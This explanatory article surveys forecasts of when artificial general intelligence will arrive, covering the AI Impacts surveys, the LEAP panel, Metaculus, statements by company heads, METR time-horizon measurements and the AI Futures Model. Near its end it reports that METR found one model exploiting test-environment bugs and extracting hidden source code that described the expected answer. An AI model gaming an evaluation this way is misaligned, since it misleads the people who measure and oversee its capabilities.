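# Timelines to Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether Education, Neuroscience, Cognitive Augmentation or Biotechnology Could Delay or Prevent It

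## What counts as AGI, and what delaying it would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to diagnosing disease. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called "timelines". Most give a median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance that AGI will exist. Human intelligence amplification is the attempt to make people substantially better at thinking, through schooling, drugs, brain implants or intervention before birth. Whether more capable people would delay AGI, prevent it or keep up with it when it came depends a good deal on what kind of system the forecaster means by AGI.

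### Four definitions and one example system

The Berkeley research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents set aside tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as jury service, and judge whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone will adopt them.

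The same surveys ask about full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should fall close together, but respondents put them decades apart. The gap was 56 years in the newest round, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents were instructed in both questions to consider feasibility and not adoption, so slow adoption probably doesn't explain the gap, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, describes full automation as including adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suspect the framing. They note that respondents reached the full-automation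 question only after making forecasts about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the date is partly a forecast of expert opinion. A footnote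 in the same publication gives a harder test, which is to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a much narrower milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Their group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts this milestone because a machine that can do AI research could build more general ones. They call the broader target Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

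Suppose a company trains a model, M, and runs it only inside its own data centers. M picks research ideas, designs experiments and writes code better than the best human team. It is mediocre at long negotiations, it has no body, and an hour of its work costs ten times a professional's hourly pay. M is a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it is not AGI by the panel's definition because it is too narrow, it costs too much and nobody can buy it. It also falls short of HLMI because it cannot do physical work such as wiring a house. Suppose the company then broadens M to all office work, cuts its cost to four times that of a person and puts it on sale. The new version meets the panel's definition but still falls short of HLMI, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people.

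| Milestone | Whom the machine must beat | Range of work | Cost condition | M in-house | M broadened and on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people | Fails | Fails |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Fails | Fails |
| LEAP panel's AGI | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times human labor | Fails | Meets |
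| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers without AI | AI research | None stated | Meets | Meets |

Existing systems are lopsided in the same way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment that led to this unevenness being called the "jagged frontier". With a model's help, 758 consultants did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a similarly difficult task that it couldn't. By September 2026 some research staff at leading AI companies were delegating all of their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), yet OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

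Because machines' abilities are this uneven, changing the definition of AGI can greatly change its expected date. The blog Planned Obsolescence estimates that the change doubles or triples the median timeline for anyone who expects AGI within a few years. Some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, and 22.3% gave that answer, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but the answer is not absurd under that definition.

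### Later, never, or level with people

An intervention delays AGI if AGI arrives later than it would have without that intervention. Moving a median forecast from 2030 to 2035 after a disappointing year is not a delay in this sense. The published dates mostly assume no such intervention. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" when they forecast HLMI, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

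The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance that AGI is still absent after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 10% a year, the median arrival is between six and seven years away. A slowdown that halves the hazard to 5% moves the median to between thirteen and fourteen years. AGI arrives later only if something lowers the hazard for a while. Possible causes, according to Sarma and colleagues, are a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Brighter people do not make chips or credit scarcer, so they could delay AGI mainly by persuading others to accept a slowdown, or by running one more competently than their predecessors would have.

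It also matters which stage the slowdown affects. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector didn't rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. A law that keeps AI out of hospitals and courts would lengthen that gap without delaying the capability itself, so it wouldn't help anyone worried about what an AI company's internal systems might do. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz adds another date to watch, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before or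 after any of the milestones in the table.

Preventing AGI requires far more than delaying it. Even a 1% chance of arrival each year gives a 63% chance of arrival within a century, so to prevent AGI, the yearly chance would have to fall to practically zero and stay there. AGI might turn out to be impossible, though only 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought so. Otherwise, a prohibition would have to hold for generations in every country able to build AGI, while the necessary hardware grew cheaper and the know-how easier to acquire. Higher ability alone would not produce such a prohibition, because people would also have to want it for as long as it was needed.

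In the remaining outcome, AGI arrives and people keep pace with it. This is harder to achieve through enhancement than delay is, because AI would keep improving. A treatment that raised every scientist's ability once, by a fixed amount, would help only until AI improved by the same amount. People would also have to compete with systems that their owners can copy at will and perhaps run for less than a salary. Even if people cannot match AGI, being able to check its work and overrule it may be enough for some purposes.

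Under some definitions, human enhancement could delay AGI by raising the standard that machines must meet. The LEAP panel compares machines with professionals as they performed in 2025, so enhancement could not delay AGI in that sense by this route. The definitions of HLMI and SAR have no such fixed date. If the best researchers became much better, an AI would also have to be better before a company preferred it, so SAR would come later even if AI progress had not slowed.

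### What IQ measures

Most studies of enhancement report their results in IQ points, or in a unit that converts to them. An IQ test is a battery of short tasks: defining words, continuing number series, completing visual patterns, repeating digits backwards. Test makers compare a person's raw score with those of a large sample of the same age, then rescale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores, is 15:

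IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average raw score) / SD of raw scores

About two-thirds of people have an IQ between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145. The scale ranks people and has no true zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. A modest rise in the average greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If everyone gained 15 points, the share above 145 on the old scale would grow about seventeenfold, from one in 740 to one in 44.

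A single score for intelligence makes sense only because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in pupils' performance across school subjects in 1904, and mental tests have shown it ever since. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what a set of measures has in common, extracts one shared factor from these tests, called general intelligence or *g*. This factor typically accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences between people across a battery of tests. Researchers don't yet know what produces *g* in the brain. It could be one property, or many separate processes that most tasks use together.

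IQ scores predict school results well and job performance less well. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of about 0.8 between general intelligence at age 11 and examination results at 16. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) lowered the standard estimate of the correlation with job performance from about 0.5 to about 0.3, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation to be explained by other factors, including knowledge, persistence, originality and the ability to work with others. IQ scores also do not measure what people want, which matters when the question is whether capable people will build AI or restrain it.

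A higher test score does not always mean greater ability. A score reflects *g*, skills specific to the test, and luck on the day, and an intervention can improve the specific skills alone. People who take the same kind of test twice usually score a few points higher the second time, and no one takes this as a rise in intelligence. James Flynn (1987) reported a much larger gain of about 20 points among young Dutch men on a pattern-reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. If that gain reflected ability, the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of 80 by the 1982 standard. Flynn doubted this, because a real gain of that size should have produced a noticeable increase in scientific discovery and invention. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues note that they lose their value when test questions leak into training data.

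A gain is more likely to be real if participants improve on several different kinds of tests, including ones they never practiced. The improvement should also last after the intervention stops and appear in school or at work.

### Where the question comes from

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated the thinker as a system made up of a trained person, language, tools and methods of work, rather than as a person working alone, which is what IQ tests examine. He proposed to redesign the whole system, starting with tools for the people who build tools, so that each improvement would speed up the next. In 1968 his laboratory demonstrated the computer mouse, linked text and shared on-screen editing.

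In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a similar feedback loop without people. He imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a modern form of the argument, which says that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both years, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

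In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared building AI with amplifying human intelligence. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought amplifying people was probably an easier way to reach it than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already done the hardest part. He did not think amplification was safe, and he worried about an amplified elite.

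In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a particular brain as software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He judged that AI would probably reach full superintelligence first. He also argued that enhancing people beforehand could help them handle it.

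### Three questions for every method

Anyone who proposes to influence whether or when AGI arrives by making people more capable has to say how large the gain in capability would be, how long it would take to have an effect, and whether it would delay AGI or bring it sooner.

The size of the gain depends partly on how many people receive it. Raising everyone's scores by two points is a different intervention from raising those of a few hundred researchers by thirty, and a study of one is poor evidence about the other.

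Lead time is the time from now until adults with higher ability are affecting research or politics. For a drug, it covers development, trials and uptake. For a method that acts on embryos, it also includes childhood and education. If such a method needed five more years of laboratory work and the first people to benefit entered research at 25, the lead time would be about 31 years, counting pregnancy. That figure has to be compared with a forecast that states its definition of AGI, because 31 years from now is after the forecast dates for some milestones in the table and before those for others.

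Whether cognitive enhancement would hasten or delay AGI is the hardest question to settle, because the abilities that help a person make AI safe or govern it are largely those that help a person build it. For example, an enhanced chip designer who joins an AI company brings the date forward, but might push it back by working to verify compliance with an AI treaty instead.

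## What surveys and forecasting panels say about arrival dates

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. No other series of AGI forecasts of its size has run as long. In 2016, the combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In the December 2024 survey, which the group did not publish until September 2026, that date was 2042.

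### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from certain leading AI research venues to take its survey. It used NeurIPS and ICML in the first two rounds and has used six venues since. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the group tries to avoid a lopsided sample by paying respondents about $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", which gives people with strong views about AI risk little reason to opt in or out.

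| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited to the newest round replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The date for the 2022 survey comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, although Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060.

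Response rates this low leave room for bias, and the likely biases would shift the forecasts in different directions. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But researchers who took their first degree in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, and in 2023 they replied only 84% as often as the average. The newest sample probably also includes few staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Few respondents are AGI enthusiasts, and in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. This lessens the concern about bias but raises doubts about accuracy, since most of the dates come from people who had given the question little sustained thought.

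### How three guesses become one date

No single respondent's answer is the published date. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years will pass before HLMI is that likely. The other half receive three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and say how likely HLMI is by the end of each. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb toward 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set how soon and how steeply. Finally they average the curves, year by year:

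F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that HLMI is feasible by year *t*, according to respondent *i*'s curve. The headline date is the year when F reaches 50%.

This method averages the probabilities people give for each year, rather than their dates, and finds the year when that average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers see even odds of arrival by 2030, 2050 and 2300, respectively. Their probabilities for 2050 might be 95%, 50% and 5%, which average 50%, so the method gives 2050. Averaging their dates would give 2127. Averaging dates would not work for real surveys because a few people give enormous numbers. In the 2023 data, the average wait people gave for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

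In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) reworked the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. The type of curve makes little difference. A gamma curve can't always pass through all three of a person's points, and it sometimes misses badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet curves that hit every point produced almost the same combined result. Whether the analyst reports HLMI alone matters much more. Adamczewski pools the answers on HLMI with those on full automation and follows the median respondent instead of the average. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore put the 50% date at 2047 or 2073. He advises against quoting a single year because respondents disagree so widely. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below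 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Tasks, occupations and a 56-year gap

Small changes in how a question is asked change the answers considerably. In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability put even odds at 17 years. Those who were asked how probable HLMI was within a given number of years put even odds at 34.

The wording of the milestone makes an even bigger difference. Researchers in the newest round gave 2042 for machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation (full automation of labor). *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post, notes that AI Impacts assigns people to one question or the other at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because machines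 that can do every task can do every job. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 30% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, and a 2% chance of full automation in the same period. Those are raw answers, so the curve-fitting and averaging did not create the gap.

One proposed explanation is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This cannot account for much of the gap. Even if such a disruption ruled out full automation, respondents would need to consider one about 93% likely within 20 years for that assumption alone to lower the estimate from 30% to 2%.

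The questions that come before the automation question are a more plausible explanation. Respondents have just named an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, so they have a hard case in mind, which the phrase "every task" doesn't prompt. But AI Impacts always asks the questions in that order, so its data can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the word "occupation".

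Some respondents may also understand the two milestones differently. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group gives probabilities of full automation near zero and another gives probabilities near 100%. He found no such split over HLMI. Perhaps the group near zero is thinking of jobs that machines will practically never do, despite the instruction to ignore jobs for which being human is the qualification. Because the published method averages everyone's probabilities, that group pushes the year with an 80% chance of full automation out to 2843.

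Changing one noun in the question moves researchers' answers by half a century, so their views about dates are not settled. Many of them seem to produce an estimate on the spot, and any one date deserves little weight. Adamczewski also found that other writers report the HLMI figure far more often than the automation figure, which makes researchers look more confident of an early date than they are.

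Changes between rounds are more informative, because the wording stays nearly constant. Since 2022 the HLMI date has moved 17 years earlier and the automation date 66 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it, then extending that pace into the future. The median field would reach that level 19 years after 2023, which is also 2042. The calculation ignores acceleration, and human-level performance in one field is a lower bar than HLMI.

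### The LEAP panel

In the eighth wave of its LEAP panel, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. By the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists first gave the probability of this, and the median was 80% in both groups. On that assumption, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Removing the assumption means multiplying each probability by 0.8, which gives 20%, 40% and 60%. Someone whose answers matched these medians would give a 50% chance by about 2057, not 2050.

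Asking panelists to predict the panel's opinion has caused confusion before. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized an earlier LEAP question that asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. A panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the others to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid", so the answers gave expected shares of votes rather than probabilities of rapid progress. The institute reworded the result in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority verdict, but that verdict could still come years after the system arrives.

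To track how forecasts have changed since 2025, the institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, not one about when AGI will arrive. Panelists rated that impact on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were modest, and a forecaster could expect a larger impact without expecting AGI any sooner.

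The LEAP panel's dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts series. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected HLMI by 2042, eight years before LEAP's experts expect a less strict milestone. The LEAP experts also answered 16 months later, after considerably more progress. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, which may explain part of the difference. The condition on LEAP's forecast doesn't explain it, because without that condition the experts' date would be about 2057 and the gap about 15 years.

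With a looser definition of AGI, the predicted dates are much earlier. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 24.3% of the 103 researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Including those who think it already exists, about two-thirds put its arrival no more than five years away. However, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have been in both groups. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but the poll is too small and informal to confirm this.

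### Metaculus and the company heads

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a public record. Its long-running question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. One system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
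- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from instructions, given a suitable robot body

Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. Leading models can now easily meet the question's exam and programming thresholds, so the date probably depends on when a system can assemble a model car and when somebody organizes the Turing test. A system could do most of the world's office work without meeting these criteria, so the forecast is a poor guide to AGI as the LEAP panel defines it.

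The heads of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that AGI would come just after 2030. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman hinted that the model might begin the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr.

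OpenAI also aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). This target is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone than to AGI, and it is not a median forecast. Amodei's 2026 date was the early end of a range, so it was not a median forecast either.

AI company leaders have information that survey respondents lack, including access to unreleased models and knowledge of their own plans. They also use their predictions to raise money and recruit staff. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

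### How the forecasts have done so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2042 or 2050, but many of the same people have made shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

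Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts. In the table, FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes 80% of the time.

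| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
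| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI Impacts respondents: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | Solution published in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on both benchmarks were higher than most but still much too low. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers underestimated it less. Company heads were mostly a little too optimistic, and reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme when the AI Futures Project published it in 2025, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. Its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's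 annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The forecasters' biggest error was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Formal validation could take several years, according to Todd, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In 2025 the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts had said 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also got the order of events wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems.

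A record like this is a reason to move AGI dates earlier, but not a strong one, because the rows of the table are not independent tests. Todd traces his early errors largely to one uncertainty. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend held, and nearly every row came out high. A forecaster who bet on speed in 2025 was therefore right about one big thing, not six, and would have missed on most of the rows if progress had slowed.

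A reader might give a 30% chance to AGI by 2032 and think the past 18 months of progress in benchmark scores and revenue were twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. That reader should raise the estimate to 46%. A reader who thinks the progress was equally likely either way should stay at 30%.

Short-term questions also tend to cover the tasks AI does best, while the date of AGI depends on the tasks it does worst. LEAP's definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, and HLMI adds all physical work. A forecaster can be right about AI's progress in mathematics and still be decades off about when it will master the last few occupations. Results on slower-moving questions support this so far, as most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

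Forecasters with a poor record don't necessarily give later AGI dates either. Superforecasters did worst in Todd's scoring, but their median AGI date is three years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Dismissing the superforecasters because they underestimated the pace of progress, and relying on the experts instead, would therefore give a later AGI date.

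## Forecasts built from trends in AI capability

Survey dates rest on respondents' judgment, often formed in a few minutes. Some forecasters instead measure what successive AI models can do, fit a trend and extend it to the level they care about. Since 2025, many of them have relied on the time horizon, a measurement from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

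### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take people. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used a 50% success rate and gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can run unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

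METR first times how long people take to do each task, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. These professionals are new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time.

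METR then gives the AI model the same tasks, along with software tools, and runs each task six times. A program scores the runs and staff review the suspicious ones. From the results METR fits a logistic curve, which links the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, which makes β about 0.8. On that curve, the model has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 34% chance of completing one that takes a person 40 hours.

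A 50% chance of success is an average over tasks, and success rates vary a lot from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and never completed another third. Repeated runs would not have helped with the tasks it never completed.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and estimate how long the horizon takes to double. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's newer fit, for models since 2023, gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

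### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling every *D* months, the wait until it reaches a target length is:

months = D × log₂(target / current horizon)

The time horizon must double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours. That takes 14 months if it doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach a working month in June 2027 or April 2028.

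The choice of target horizon matters more. Going from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 3.6 more doublings, or another 14 to 25 months. Nobody knows whether a horizon of a month, a year or ten years corresponds to AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to full automation of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo had already cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

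The pace of growth could also change. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep doing so once this training took up a sizable share of their computing power.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

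| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
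| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR had added no model since May 8. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The wide interval for Mythos Preview is an example of this unreliability.

Cheating by models has made the measurement less reliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if the runs in which it cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not endorse any of the three figures. Anyone extending the trend from December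 2026 therefore starts from a spring measurement whose upper bound is more than six times its lower bound.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon as an input to a simulation of how AI companies progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides that progress into three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecaster guesses what time horizon it would have and extends the trend to that horizon, with some corrections. Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which would delay the date, while AI that helps with its own development would bring it forward. The horizon might also grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

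An Automated Coder makes experiments quicker to program, but the company still has a limited number of chips to run them on. The second stage therefore depends on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

In the third stage, AI improves AI without human help. An explosion depends on research taste improving faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7, and so on. All of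 them would fit into four years, unless the process hit some other limit first. The group's simulations include both outcomes.

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 in the earlier model; 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo; early 2032 for Lifland |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 for Kokotajlo; mid 2030 for Lifland |
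| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 for Kokotajlo; January 2029 for Halstead; January 2030 for Lifland |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 for all the group's forecasters |

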